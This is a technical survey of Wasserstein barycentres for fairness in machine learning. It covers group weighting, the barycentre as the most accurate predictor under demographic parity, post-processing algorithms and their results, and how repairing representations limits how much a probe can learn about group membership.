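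This increase depends on how unequal the groups are in size. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, the average squared displacement is p(1 − p)W₂² with population weights and ¼W₂² with uniform weights. Montesuma uses uniform weights to treat all groups equally, and contrasts them with the population weights in earlier work by Gordaliza and colleagues. In Adult, where 67.5% of the people are men, uniform weights raise the average squared displacement by 14%. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending with a 60–40 split between African Americans and white people, they raise it by only 4%. For a minority of 1%, they would multiply it by 25. Montesuma's fairness experiments use only uniform weights, so they do not test which weights work better.

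### Who bears the change

Under population weights, the smaller group accounts for most of the total squared displacement. In the example, members of B make up 30% of the people but account for 70% of the total. With two groups, each group's share of the total equals the other group's share of the population. With uniform weights, the mean squared displacement is the same in both groups.

However, a large displacement can benefit a group. With population weights, A's mean falls by 3 points and B's rises by 7. If high scores bring loans, B does better with these weights than with uniform weights, which raise its mean by only 5 points. B would do better still if the target were A's distribution. If the scores are insurance premiums, lower scores are better, so B would prefer a target closer to its own distribution.

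The choice of weights also matters to the decision maker. Population weights leave the overall mean at 47, but uniform weights lower it to 45, so an insurer would collect about 4% less in premiums unless it raised everyone's premium afterwards.

Within each group, the change also falls mostly on people whose scores are high for that group. Two standard deviations below the group mean, the score is 30 in both groups and stays at 30 under either set of weights. Two standard deviations above it, population weights lower the score of a member of A from 70 to 64 and raise that of a member of B from 50 to 64.

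### Equal distances and the furthest group

Uniform weights always give equal distances with two groups, because the barycentre lies halfway between them, but generally not with three or more. In the earlier example, where everyone in the three groups scores 0, 1 and 10 respectively, the uniform barycentre puts everyone at 3.67, at distances of 3.67, 2.67 and 6.33 from the groups. The target is closer to the first two groups because they are near each other, even though all three have the same weight.

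If we want to protect the group that moves furthest, we can minimise the largest distance instead. This moves everyone to 5, so the groups at 0, 1 and 10 move distances of 5, 4 and 5. No target makes all three distances equal, because no single point is equally far from all three groups, and spreading the target out adds the same amount to every squared distance. The target at 5 also depends only on the two outer groups, so moving the middle group from 1 to 9 would not change it.

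A target that is equally far from every group can also be farther from all of them than it needs to be. Suppose each of three groups is a single point in the plane, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). The point (5, −12) is at a distance of 13 from all of them. The point (5, 0) is at unequal distances of 5, 5 and 1, but every group would move less to reach it. Equal distance is therefore a reasonable aim only if the distances are also limited.

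Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024), in *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter*, combine the two. To save computation, they replace W₂ with the sliced Wasserstein distance SW, which projects both distributions onto a line, finds W₂² there by sorting, and averages the result over random directions. Their target Q minimises

(1/k) Σ SW²(Pᵢ, Q)

subject to the condition that the average of |SW²(Pᵢ, Q) − SW²(Pⱼ, Q)| over all pairs of groups is at most ε. They point out that no solution may exist if ε is too small, as with the groups at 0, 1 and 10. In practice, nobody knows in advance which values are possible. Replacing the condition with a penalty avoids this problem but introduces a penalty weight that someone has to tune.

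Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose three substitutes that need no tuning. The simplest minimises the largest sliced distance from the target to any group. The second finds the largest distance in each direction and averages over directions. This average is never smaller than the first objective, and sampling random directions gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The third gives more weight to directions where the largest distance is greatest. All three limit the worst case without requiring equal distances, so they make the distances similar only indirectly.

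In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, four groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and with means (0, 0), (20, 0), (18, 8) and (18, −8). The exact uniform barycentre has mean (14, 0), which is 14 from the isolated group and 6 from the nearest one. The largest distance is smallest when the mean is at about (10.8, 0), which is about 10.8 from three groups and 9.2 from the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues found that all three substitutes gave more equal distances than the uniform barycentre. The penalty version gave the most equal distances, but its results were sensitive to the penalty weight.

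They also averaged two three-dimensional car shapes of 2,048 points each. After 10,000 steps, the squared W₂ distances to the two shapes differed by 1.55 for the uniform sliced barycentre and by 0.84 for the third substitute. The third substitute also had a lower average squared distance, 39.18 compared with 39.81. For two shapes, the exact uniform W₂ barycentre already has equal distances and the smallest average, so the improvement must come from the optimisation or from the use of sliced distances.

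The most relevant experiment for learned representations used MNIST images of handwritten digits, with the ten digits as groups. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the target and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to bring each digit's representations close to that target. The average difference between the groups' squared distances, multiplied by 100, was 17.7 without any such penalty, 5.2 with the uniform one and 1.8 with the third substitute. The benefit was much smaller for the generated images, where the figures were 7.8, 7.1 and 7.5, and the third substitute did worse than the uniform penalty. Each figure is the best from a search over learning rates, so the figures for one method may come from different runs. None of the experiments involved demographic groups.

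### Splitting and merging groups

Uniform weights make the target independent of group sizes, but not of the number of groups. Suppose we split A into two halves that both have A's distribution. That distribution now has two thirds of the weight, so the uniform barycentre's mean moves from 45 to 46.7. The barycentre's squared distance from A's distribution falls from 31.25 to 13.9, and its squared distance from B's rises to 55.6, although nobody's score has changed. Feldman and colleagues' median changes even more. Two of the three groups now have the same score at every rank, so the target becomes A's distribution.

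This kind of split does not change the population-weighted barycentre, because the two halves together have the same weight as before. If the subgroups differ, the barycentre keeps its mean but may become narrower. This is because its variance and the transport cost always add up to the variance of the mixture, and splitting cannot reduce the transport cost. The target that minimises the largest distance does not change when a group is split into identical halves, but it can move a long way if the split reveals an outlying subgroup.

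The effect can be large in real data. One of Montesuma's datasets, the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, is divided into four groups by sex and by whether a person is Black. Black people make up 26% of the data but two of the four groups, so uniform weights give them half the influence on the target. The law school data that Zehlike and colleagues use cover 21,792 students in seven ethnic categories. Uniform weights would give one seventh of the influence to a small, noisy sample of roughly 110 American Indian students, as much as to the white students, who make up 84% of the total.

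Merging small groups into one category reduces this noise but weakens the repair. After the repair, the merged category as a whole will match the other groups, but the groups inside it will still differ from one another.

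## The barycentre as the best prediction target under demographic parity

Zehlike and colleagues justify the barycentre by assuming that the harm of changing a score grows with the square of the change. This assumption is unnecessary when the score is the best available prediction of a numerical outcome, because the mean squared change then equals the increase in mean squared prediction error. In that case, the barycentre is the most accurate target that satisfies demographic parity. Chzhen and colleagues and, independently, Le Gouic and colleagues proved this in 2020.

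### The cost of parity

Let X be a person's features other than their group, and let η(x, s) be the average outcome Y among people in group s with features x. No other function of x and s predicts Y with a smaller mean squared error. Let P_s be the distribution of η(X, S) in group s, and p_s the group's share of the population. Among all predictors g(X, S) that are independent of S, the smallest possible mean squared error is

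E(Y − η)² + min Σ p_s W₂²(P_s, Q), over all distributions Q

The first term is the error of the best unconstrained predictor. The second is the error added by requiring parity, and the Q that attains it is the barycentre with population weights. The best fair predictor moves each η(x, s) to the barycentre's score at the same rank.

The proof has three steps. First, Y − η averages to zero among people with the same features and group, so it is uncorrelated with any function of the two. For every predictor g, therefore,

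E(Y − g)² = E(Y − η)² + E(η − g)²

If g satisfies parity, its predictions have the same distribution Q in every group. Within group s, the pairs (η, g) form a coupling of P_s and Q, so their mean squared difference is at least W₂²(P_s, Q). The extra error averaged over the groups is therefore at least Σ p_s W₂²(P_s, Q), which is smallest when Q is the barycentre. Let T_s be the optimal transport map from P_s to the barycentre. The predictor T_s(η(x, s)) has the same distribution in every group, and its extra error equals this minimum.

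Both papers assume that each P_s has a density, but only the third step uses this, to ensure that the maps T_s exist. If many people share a score, Le Gouic and colleagues reach the same minimum by randomly assigning different predictions to tied people. The third step also requires access to the sensitive attribute, since T_s differs between groups. The lower bound in the second step needs neither assumption. It also covers predictors that ignore the group, because a function of x alone is a special case of a function of x and s. A predictor that satisfies parity without access to the attribute therefore has an error at least as large as this minimum.

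Suppose the scores in the A/B example are the best predictions of some outcome. As before, a member of A with 60 and a member of B with 45 both receive 55.5. Parity adds 26.25, the transport cost calculated earlier, to the mean squared error, regardless of how predictable the outcome is. This increases the error by about a quarter if the best unconstrained predictor has an error of 100, and more than triples it if that predictor has an error of 10.

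Chzhen and colleagues also calculate the cost of parity to an employer when the predictions are salaries. For a matched pair, total pay changes by the difference between the two groups' shares times the difference between the two salaries. In the example, the pair's pay rises from 105 to 111, but the employer's total bill stays the same because for every three members of B who gain 10.5 each, seven members of A lose 4.5 each.

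The theorem measures error against recorded outcomes. In the salary example, Y is the current market salary, which Chzhen and colleagues note may be discriminatory. If it is, some of the measured error may arise because the predictions differ from discriminatory pay.

Le Gouic and colleagues prove a more general formula for any fairness criterion that depends only on the distribution of predictions within each group. The minimum increase in mean squared error is the smallest weighted sum of squared W₂ distances from the P_s to a set of distributions that meets the criterion. Weak parity, for example, requires only equal means. Shifting each group's predictions to the overall mean without changing their spread achieves this with the smallest increase in error, which is 0.21 × 10² = 21 in the A/B example. Strong parity increases the error by only 5.25 more than weak parity.

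The weights in the theorem depend on how we count errors. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) allows any weights, as long as the error and the barycentre use the same ones. Population weights count every person equally. If we instead count each group's average error equally, whatever the group's size, the uniform barycentre minimises the error among targets that satisfy demographic parity.

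### The post-processing algorithm

In practice, nobody knows η or the distributions P_s exactly. Chzhen and colleagues start from any trained predictor and estimate the rest from a sample of people whose group and features they know. The sample doesn't need to include outcomes, so it can be much larger than the training data.

1. Split each group's sample into two halves and compute everyone's prediction.
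2. Add a tiny random number to each prediction, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to break ties. This is called jittering.
3. Sort the predictions in each half.
4. For a new person, jitter the prediction and find its rank in the first half of their own group's sample.
5. Read off the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group's sample, and average these values with the groups' shares as weights.

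The sorting happens only once, and each new prediction then takes one quick search through a sorted list.

Chzhen and colleagues prove two bounds on the remaining disparity that hold for any data distribution and any initial predictor. Both concern the largest gap between two groups in the share of people below any cut-off. If we average over all the samples we might have drawn, the gap is at most 2/(N + 2), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample, and it is zero if the two samples are the same size. This holds because a new person is equally likely to land at any position among the sorted predictions of their own group, whatever the distribution. Jittering is essential here because ties would make some positions more likely than others.

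But an organisation usually draws one sample and then uses the resulting predictor for everyone. The expected gap is then at most 6/√(N + 1), so guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 5 percentage points takes about 14,400 people in the smaller group. For a group of 110, like the American Indian students in the law school data, the bound is 57 points, which is almost no guarantee. Actual gaps can be much smaller than the bound.

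The algorithm's accuracy depends on the initial predictor. Chzhen and colleagues show that its predictions approach the best fair ones as the data grow, if the initial predictor approaches η and the density of its values in each group stays between two positive constants. They consider the lower limit on the density a strong assumption and suspect that the result holds without it.

### Results on five datasets

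Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm on data about crime in US communities and on four sets of grades, from law students, the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY), Portuguese school pupils, and an unnamed university. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this 30 times. They measured disparity as the largest gap between groups in the share of people below any cut-off, so 0 means parity and 1 means complete separation. The table shows the results for NLSY, where the sensitive attribute is race and grades run from 0 to 1. For each type of model, it includes the rival fair method with the lowest disparity. Two rivals for linear models had almost the same disparity, so the table shows the more accurate one.

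| Model | Method | Mean squared error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No fairness constraint | .153 | .73 |
| Linear | Oneto and colleagues | .156 | .50 |
| Linear | Barycentre | .203 | .09 |
| Kernel | No fairness constraint | .061 | .58 |
| Kernel | Oneto and colleagues | .066 | .06 |
| Kernel | Barycentre | .081 | .03 |
| Random forest | No fairness constraint | .055 | .55 |
| Random forest | Agarwal and colleagues | .065 | .07 |
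| Random forest | Barycentre | .070 | .03 |

Linear models with the barycentre had 30% more error and 82% less disparity than those with the rival method. The contrast was smaller with kernel models and random forests, which can fit curved relationships. A kernel model with the rival method had less error and less disparity than the linear model with the barycentre, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of fairness method. Across all five datasets, random forests with the barycentre averaged about 12% more error and 53% less disparity than those with the method of Agarwal and colleagues.

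The rivals were more accurate but left more disparity, which is consistent with the theorem because it concerns exact parity and the true η.

Chzhen and colleagues report disparities of 0.02 to 0.04 for the barycentre, but figures this low call for some caution. The Portuguese data cover 649 pupils, so each test set contains about 195. Even if the predictions satisfied parity exactly, two random groups of about 100 pupils would differ by roughly 0.12 on this measure by chance. The lower figures would be possible if, for example, the sample used for ranking included the test pupils.

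### Yes-or-no decisions

A classifier usually computes the probability of a positive outcome and accepts everyone above a cut-off. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) looks for the common target that changes the fewest decisions. Moving a score from x to T(x) changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between the two. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability |T(x) − x|. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the average displacement, and the best target minimises the weighted sum of Wasserstein-1 distances. That target is the weighted median from the earlier comparison of targets, which for two groups of unequal size is the majority's distribution.

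The classifier that changes the fewest decisions is not necessarily the most accurate. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity comes from the Wasserstein-2 barycentre. It accepts a person if their score is at least ½ after being moved to the barycentre.

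Parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group, and for any given rate, accepting the top-ranked people in each group is most accurate. Accepting someone whose probability of a positive outcome is r, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. If we accept the people at rank t in every group, the average change is 2q(t) − 1, where q(t) is the weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank. This average is the barycentre's score at rank t, so accepting these people increases the expected number of correct decisions when that score is above ½.

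Suppose we read the scores in the A/B example as percentages and use a cut-off of 50%. The unconstrained classifier accepts 50% of A and 2% of B, with an error rate of 41.4%. The best fair classifier accepts 36% of each group, with an error rate of 42.8%. Moving B's scores to A's distribution would accept 50% of each group and raise the error rate to 43.2%. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that parity increases the error rate by at most the square root of the increase in mean squared error it causes. Here that limit is 5.1 percentage points, and the actual increase is 1.4.

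Their theorem also means that a designer who needs equal acceptance rates at only one cut-off can use scores that satisfy parity at every cut-off (strong parity) without losing accuracy. The same scores, with a different cut-off, also give the best classifier under several other measures of performance, including the F-score, which is common when positive cases are rare.

Jiang and colleagues tested two approaches based on the Wasserstein-1 distance. One post-processes the scores of a logistic regression, and the other adds a penalty on the distances to the barycentre during training. On Adult, the unconstrained model had an error of 14.2% and a disparity of 0.413 at a cut-off of ½. Post-processing cut the disparity to 0.013 but raised the error to 17.4%, while the penalty cut the disparity to 0.014 and raised the error to 19.9%. On German Credit, the penalty removed all disparity at this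 cut-off but had an error of 30.6%, about the same as accepting every loan applicant, since about 30% of them are bad risks.

Using the mixture as the target instead of the barycentre gave a lower error on Adult (16.5%) but a higher disparity (0.032). On German Credit, the mixture did slightly better on both measures. The barycentre minimises changes averaged over all cut-offs, so another target can do better at a particular cut-off.

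### Partial parity

An organisation may accept some disparity in return for greater accuracy. Chzhen and Schreuder measure a predictor's unfairness as the weighted sum of squared W₂ distances from the groups' prediction distributions to their barycentre. For the best unconstrained predictor η, this equals the minimum increase in mean squared error needed to achieve parity, so unfairness and prediction error are in the same units.

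Let V be the square root of the cost of parity, L the root-mean-square difference between η and another predictor g, and R the square root of g's remaining unfairness. One way to reach parity from η is to change the predictions to g and then move each group to the barycentre of g's predictions. By the triangle inequality, the whole move is no longer than L + R. But no way of reaching parity is shorter than V, so

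L + R ≥ V

Equality holds when g moves every prediction the same fraction θ of the way to the barycentre, which is the partial repair of Zehlike and colleagues. These predictors form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no predictor can have less error than one of them without more unfairness, or less unfairness without more error.

To reduce the unfairness R² to a share α of its original value, we need θ = 1 − √α, which adds (1 − √α)² times as much error as full parity would. Halving the unfairness therefore adds only 8.6% of the error that full parity adds. In the A/B example, the unfairness falls from 26.25 to 13.1 and the mean squared error rises by 2.25.

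This trade-off looks favourable partly because it is measured in squared distances. The W₂ distance between the groups has fallen by only 29%. Halving it would require a quarter of the full mean-square change, as with θ = ½ earlier. Xu and Strohmer use distances instead of their squares, so their frontier is a straight line, and equal reductions in the distance add equal amounts to the root-mean-square change.

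In place of R, Xu and Strohmer use the root-mean-square W₂ distance between pairs of groups, divided by √2. This equals R for scores on a line. Xu and Strohmer also state the theorem for vector predictions, but it can fail there with three or more groups. One counterexample has three equally weighted groups, each split between two opposite points on the unit circle, along lines 60° apart. Every pair of groups is at distance 1, so Xu and Strohmer's measure is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, but V is √(5/9) ≈ 0.75 because no matching is best for all three pairs at once. The unconstrained predictor has L = 0, so it falls below their claimed frontier. The counterexample still holds if small discs replace the points, so that the groups have densities. Chzhen and Schreuder's measure avoids this problem because the triangle inequality holds in any number of dimensions.

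More data cannot remove the error that parity adds. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably meets the fairness requirement has an error of at least (1 − √α)² times this added error, however large the sample. In a linear model they study, where the groups' outcomes differ by a constant, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations, so with enough data most of the remaining error comes from parity.

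### Does rank within a group measure merit?

The barycentre gives the same prediction to people who have the same rank within their respective groups. A critic may object that ranking high within a group doesn't make someone good in absolute terms. If the scores accurately predict repayment, a borrower with a score of 60 is more likely to repay than one with a score of 45.

Xu and Strohmer defend the rule as a form of proportional equality, an idea they trace to Plato and Aristotle. People who are equally well qualified relative to their own group receive the same result. They add that the rule avoids a known abuse of demographic parity because it selects the top scorers of every group. In that abuse, an organisation picks members of a minority carelessly and then cites their poor results as evidence against the group.

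This defence is convincing if the groups differ because of unequal opportunities or biased measurement, but the theorem does not show that this is why they differ. The barycentre matches people by rank because this keeps the squared error small, and it would do the same if the differences between the groups were entirely real.

Ranks can also be less reliable in one group than in another. B's predictions may have a smaller standard deviation than A's because B's members are more alike, or because the features predict their outcomes less accurately. If the features are less accurate, a good model's predictions for B stay close to the average. Moving to the barycentre then multiplies the differences between these predictions by 1.7, although the evidence for them is weak.

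### Treating similar people differently

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, whatever their group. A common formal version limits how much two people's predictions can differ, in proportion to how different the people are. Demographic parity is a form of group fairness, since it constrains only the distribution of predictions in each group.

The two can conflict sharply. In the A/B example, a person with a prediction of 50 receives 47 in group A and 64 in group B. Gaucher and colleagues show the same conflict in a classifier that, without a constraint, accepts 70% of one group and 24% of the other. The best fair classifier accepts 47% of each, which requires a cut-off of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. It therefore rejects someone in the first group with a 79% chance of a positive outcome and accepts someone in the second with a 21% chance.

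Partial parity reduces the conflict. In the A/B example, halving the unfairness reduces the gap between the two people with 50 from 17 points to 5. Chzhen and Schreuder show that the order of predictions within each group stays the same at every level of partial parity.

Whether there is a conflict depends on what makes two people similar. Suppose skill has the same distribution in both groups and pay rises with skill in both, but employers pay one group less at every level of skill. Equally skilled people then have the same rank in their groups, so the barycentre gives them the same salary, whereas the original predictions gave them different ones. If we judge similarity by skill, the barycentre treats similar people more alike. People from different groups with the same original prediction end up with different salaries, but they also differ in skill.

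### Predicting without the attribute

The best fair predictor needs an attribute that may be illegal to use or unavailable. Xu and Strohmer also point out a privacy risk, because the attribute must accompany each person's data until the last step. If a second organisation combines the adjusted predictions with other data, it needs the attribute again. This is one reason they prefer to repair the data before training.

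Sometimes the group attribute is not needed to make the barycentre's predictions. In the example of equally skilled groups, the barycentre's prediction at each level of skill is the population-weighted average of the two groups' salaries. This is also the best prediction from skill alone, so a model fitted without the attribute would make the same prediction.

In general, a model without the attribute has to rely on what the other features reveal about it. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, let η(x) be the probability of a positive outcome given only the features x. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that someone with these features belongs to A or B, and p_A and p_B the groups' shares. If we maximise accuracy subject to equal acceptance rates, the best rule accepts a person when

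2η(x) − 1 ≥ c (a(x)/p_A − b(x)/p_B)

where we choose the constant c to make the rates equal. If the unconstrained classifier accepts more of A, then c is positive, and people whose features are more typical of A face a higher cut-off.

This rule in effect treats people according to the group their features suggest. A member of B whose features are typical of A faces the higher cut-off, even though the rule is meant to help B. The rule can also reverse the order of two people in the same group, which the barycentre never does when the attribute is available. Gaucher and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the problem without the attribute reduces to the problem with it. They say their results support earlier experimental evidence from Lipton and colleagues that such models have serious problems.

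As a practical compromise, Jiang and colleagues use the attribute to compute the penalty during training but leave it out of the model's inputs, so nobody has to supply it later. On Adult, this raised the error from 19.9% to 23.0%, although disparity fell slightly, from 0.014 to 0.010. Labelling everyone a low earner would do almost as well, with an error of about 24%. On German Credit, the error stayed at 30.6%, but that model was already no better than accepting everyone.

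### Several attributes at once

To protect several attributes together, we can treat each combination of their values as a group. For example, sex and race with two categories each give four groups. The theorem applies to these groups unchanged, and parity across all of them implies parity for each attribute separately. Jiang and colleagues define groups this way, and Xu and Strohmer allow the sensitive attribute to be a vector.

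Scores can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for race separately without satisfying it for the groups formed by combining the two. Suppose that a population consists of four equally sized groups, in which all Black women and white men score 1 and all Black men and white women score 0. Half of each sex and half of each race then score 1, so repairing the scores for sex and then for race would leave the differences between the four groups unchanged. The barycentre of all four groups gives everyone the same score, ½. This raises the mean squared error by 0.25, which is the entire variance of the original scores.

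The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people has on average about 310 in each. For a group of this size, Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is 34 percentage points, compared with 8 points for two groups of 5,000. Jiang and colleagues bound how far the weighted distance to the barycentre in the population can exceed the distance in the sample. To keep the excess below 0.1 with 95% probability, their result requires about 28,000 people per group with two groups and 130,000 with four. These bounds are conservative, but they show why an organisation may have to choose between protecting many small groups and protecting a few large ones more reliably.

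## When moving data to a barycentre removes sensitive information

An organisation that shares features or representations cannot know which models other people will train on them, so it needs a single repair that hides group membership whichever models they use.

Moving every group exactly to one distribution achieves this. Let T_s be the map for group s, and let X̃ = T_S(X) be a person's repaired features. If every group's map leads to the same distribution Q, then for any set A of possible values and every group s,

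P(X̃ ∈ A | S = s) = Q(A)

The right-hand side does not depend on s, so X̃ is independent of S. Any function f of X̃ is also independent of S, because f(X̃) falls in a set B exactly when X̃ falls in the set of points that f maps to B, and that set has the same probability in every group. The function may be a premium formula, a neural network or a probe built to find the attribute. It may also use random numbers, as long as they do not depend on the group.

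*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictions can satisfy fairness criteria while the representation behind them still reveals the sensitive attribute. For example, a classifier that accepts everyone satisfies demographic parity on any representation, but another classifier that uses the same representation may not.

As with scores, any common target would hide the group. What distinguishes the barycentre is that it requires the smallest mean squared displacement.

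### What the smallest displacement preserves

A small displacement limits how much accuracy a classifier can lose. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and moving a person's features by one unit changes their probability of a positive outcome by at most K. Compare the best classifier that sees X and S with the best one that sees only X̃. As del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove, the error rate rises by at most

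2√2 K (Σ p_s W₂²(P_s, Q))^½

where p_s is the share of group s and P_s its original distribution. The barycentre with population weights minimises this bound. (The 2019 version of the paper lists Gordaliza as first author.)

The bound can be loose. If we read the scores in the A/B example as percentages, K is 0.01 and the bound is 14.5 percentage points. The actual increase, calculated earlier, is 1.4 points. Del Barrio and colleagues describe the bound as guidance for choosing a target and do not claim that the barycentre gives the most accurate classifier.

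Moving data to a barycentre may not allow the most accurate predictions, even compared with other ways of giving the groups identical distributions. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 0 to 1, and the answers are uniformly distributed in both. In the first group the outcome equals the answer x, but the second group's form had the scale reversed, so there the outcome is 1 − x. The two distributions are already identical, so moving the data to their barycentre leaves every answer unchanged. The best prediction from x alone is then ½ for everyone, with a mean squared error of 1/12. Reversing the second group's answers would also leave both groups uniform, and would make perfect predictions possible.

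This example contradicts a lemma in Xu and Strohmer's work on data representation. According to the lemma, any repaired features independent of S are a function of the barycentre's features, so no other repair could be more informative. The reversed answers are independent of S, but nobody could compute them from x without knowing the group.

Xu and Strohmer (2025) make a weaker claim in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, a later paper on feature unlearning, which aims to remove an attribute's influence from what a model releases. They measure usefulness within each group, as if the user also knew S. By this standard, the barycentre or any other target loses nothing when its maps are reversible, because anyone who knows the group can recover the original features.

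### The best possible probe

When repair is not exact, we need to know how much a probe could still learn. The balanced error of a probe is the average of its error rates in the two groups, so guessing gives 50% however unequal the groups are in size. Suppose the probe assigns everyone in a region R of the feature space to group A and everyone else to B. Its balanced error is

½[1 − P_A(R) + P_B(R)] = ½[1 − (P_A(R) − P_B(R))]

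The best region maximises P_A(R) − P_B(R), and this maximum is the total variation between the groups. The smallest possible balanced error is therefore (1 − total variation)/2, as del Barrio and colleagues also prove. In the A/B example, the total variation is 0.55, so the best probe averages 77% accuracy across the two groups.

Total variation (TV) also limits the disparity of every yes-or-no classifier that uses only these features. If the classifier accepts a fraction a of one group, it accepts at most a + TV of the other, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is at least a/(a + TV). To guarantee that the classifier meets the four-fifths rule, TV must be at most a/4. For a lender that accepts 20% of the disadvantaged group, TV must be at most 0.05, which means that no probe can exceed 52.5% balanced accuracy. If a probe reaches 60%, the bound allows a ratio of one half.

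In the 2025 paper, Xu and Strohmer use mutual information, which measures how much the released data reduce uncertainty about S. It is zero exactly when the data and S are independent, and further processing of the data cannot increase it. For two equally large groups, if the mutual information is 0.01 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), no probe can predict S with more than about 57% accuracy.

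Mutual information is an average over groups, so the same limit on it protects small groups less. If I is the mutual information and p is a group's share of the population, the total variation distance between that group's distribution and the mixture is at most √(I/(2p)). At 0.01 nats, this bound is 0.1 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.71 for a group that makes up 1%. A model can therefore meet a strict limit on mutual information and still expose many members of a small minority.

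### Partial and random repair

Partial repair, which moves each point a fraction θ of the way to the barycentre, shrinks the W₂ distance between the groups by the same fraction, but it may not reduce total variation at all. Del Barrio and colleagues show this with two uniform distributions of width 1. Suppose one group lies between 10 and 11 and the other between −11 and −10, so that corresponding points are 21 apart. With θ = 0.95 they are still 1.05 apart, which is more than the width of each group, so the groups do not overlap and a probe can identify everyone's group.

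They propose random repair instead, which moves each person all the way to the barycentre with probability λ, independently of the others, and otherwise leaves them where they are. They prove that the total variation between the groups is then at most 1 − λ. It equals 1 − λ times the original total variation, because the repaired parts of the two groups are identical and cancel out. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, a 2020 paper on explaining bias in classifiers, also favours random repair because it controls total variation tightly.

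That control can require more displacement. In the A/B example, partial repair with θ = ½ and random repair with λ = ½ both reduce the total variation from 0.55 to about 0.27, but the mean squared displacement is 6.6 for partial repair and 13.1 for random repair. Random repair has a clear advantage when the groups barely overlap, as in the uniform example.

It also spreads the remaining leakage unevenly. With λ = 0.95 in the uniform example, the best probe's balanced accuracy is only 52.5%, but the 5% of people whose data did not move are identifiable with certainty. Low average leakage may therefore not be enough if disclosure harms the people identified. Two members of the same group with identical features can also end up with different values because of the coin.

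### Equal means and equal covariances

Many fairness methods do not equalise the whole distribution. According to *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the most common way to compare groups' predictions during training is to penalise the difference between their means.

If groups have equal mean representations, no linear probe can predict group membership with a lower average convex loss than a probe that gives everyone the same score. Training usually minimises a loss of this kind, such as that of logistic regression. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, so equal mean representations give the groups equal mean scores. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that mean score, so giving everyone the mean score does at least as well. LEACE, the erasure method that Askari and Golnari applied to chest X-rays, relies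 on this fact.

The guarantee covers the average loss on the data used to fit the method, not the ranking of individual people or the accuracy at a particular cut-off. The linear probe's partial success in the experiment therefore does not contradict the guarantee. The small neural network's near-perfect result shows how much information can remain outside the means.

The A/B example shows how a probe can use this information. Subtracting each group's mean centres both groups at zero but leaves their standard deviations at 10 and 5. A logistic regression on x then does no better than chance, but assigning everyone above 6.8 to A gives a balanced accuracy of 58%. A probe that uses the magnitude of x, and assigns everyone further than 6.8 from zero to A, reaches 66%, the highest possible.

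Affine maps, which stretch and shift the data, can equalise the covariances as well. If the groups' data are normally distributed, this makes their distributions identical, because the mean and covariance fully determine a normal distribution. Other distributions may still differ. For example, if one group's values are −1 and 1 with equal probability and the other's follow a standard normal distribution, both have mean 0 and variance 1, but a probe can identify each person's group by checking whether their value is exactly −1 or 1.

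Affine repair can even make leakage worse. In the earlier example, both groups have clusters near 20 and 80, with 60% of A and 40% of B in the lower cluster. Before repair, the best probe has a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The variances are already equal, so affine repair only shifts the groups to a common mean. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's clusters move to 23.6 and 83.6, and B's move to 11.6 and 71.6. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 2, a probe can then tell the groups apart with 99.9% accuracy. Moving both groups to the exact barycentre would remove the difference.

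Xu and Strohmer argue that equal means and covariances are enough to hide the group from methods that use only those statistics, and they give principal component analysis (PCA) and K-means as examples. They are right about PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, but wrong about K-means, which divides data into clusters of nearby points. With four clusters, K-means would separate A from B almost perfectly in this example.

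### A small Wasserstein distance does not prevent leakage

Algorithms that compute barycentres usually leave a small distance between the repaired groups. If everyone in one group has the value 0 and everyone in the other has 0.001, the W₂ distance is only 0.001, but the total variation is 1, and a cut-off at 0.0005 identifies everyone's group. W₂ can also be large when the groups are hard to tell apart. If two groups are identical and we move 1% of one group by 1,000 units, W₂ rises to 100 while the total variation is at most 0.01.

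A small W₂ does constrain probes that respond smoothly to their input. If a probe's output changes by at most L when its input moves by one unit, the average outputs for the two groups differ by at most L·W₂. In the example, where the groups are 0.001 apart, a probe that outputs 0 for one group and 1 for the other would have to rise by at least 1,000 per unit. But standardising the feature to unit variance, a routine step before training, can undo this protection. If the groups are equally large, it would widen the gap from 0.001 to 2.

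Adding noise gives a stronger guarantee. If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate in both groups, the total variation between them becomes at most W₂/(2σ). This is because the noise turns each pair of matched points into two distributions, which overlap more when the points are closer relative to σ. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 limits the total variation to 0.05, so no probe can exceed 52.5% balanced accuracy. The noise must be large compared with the remaining distance between the groups but small compared with the differences that useful predictions rely on.

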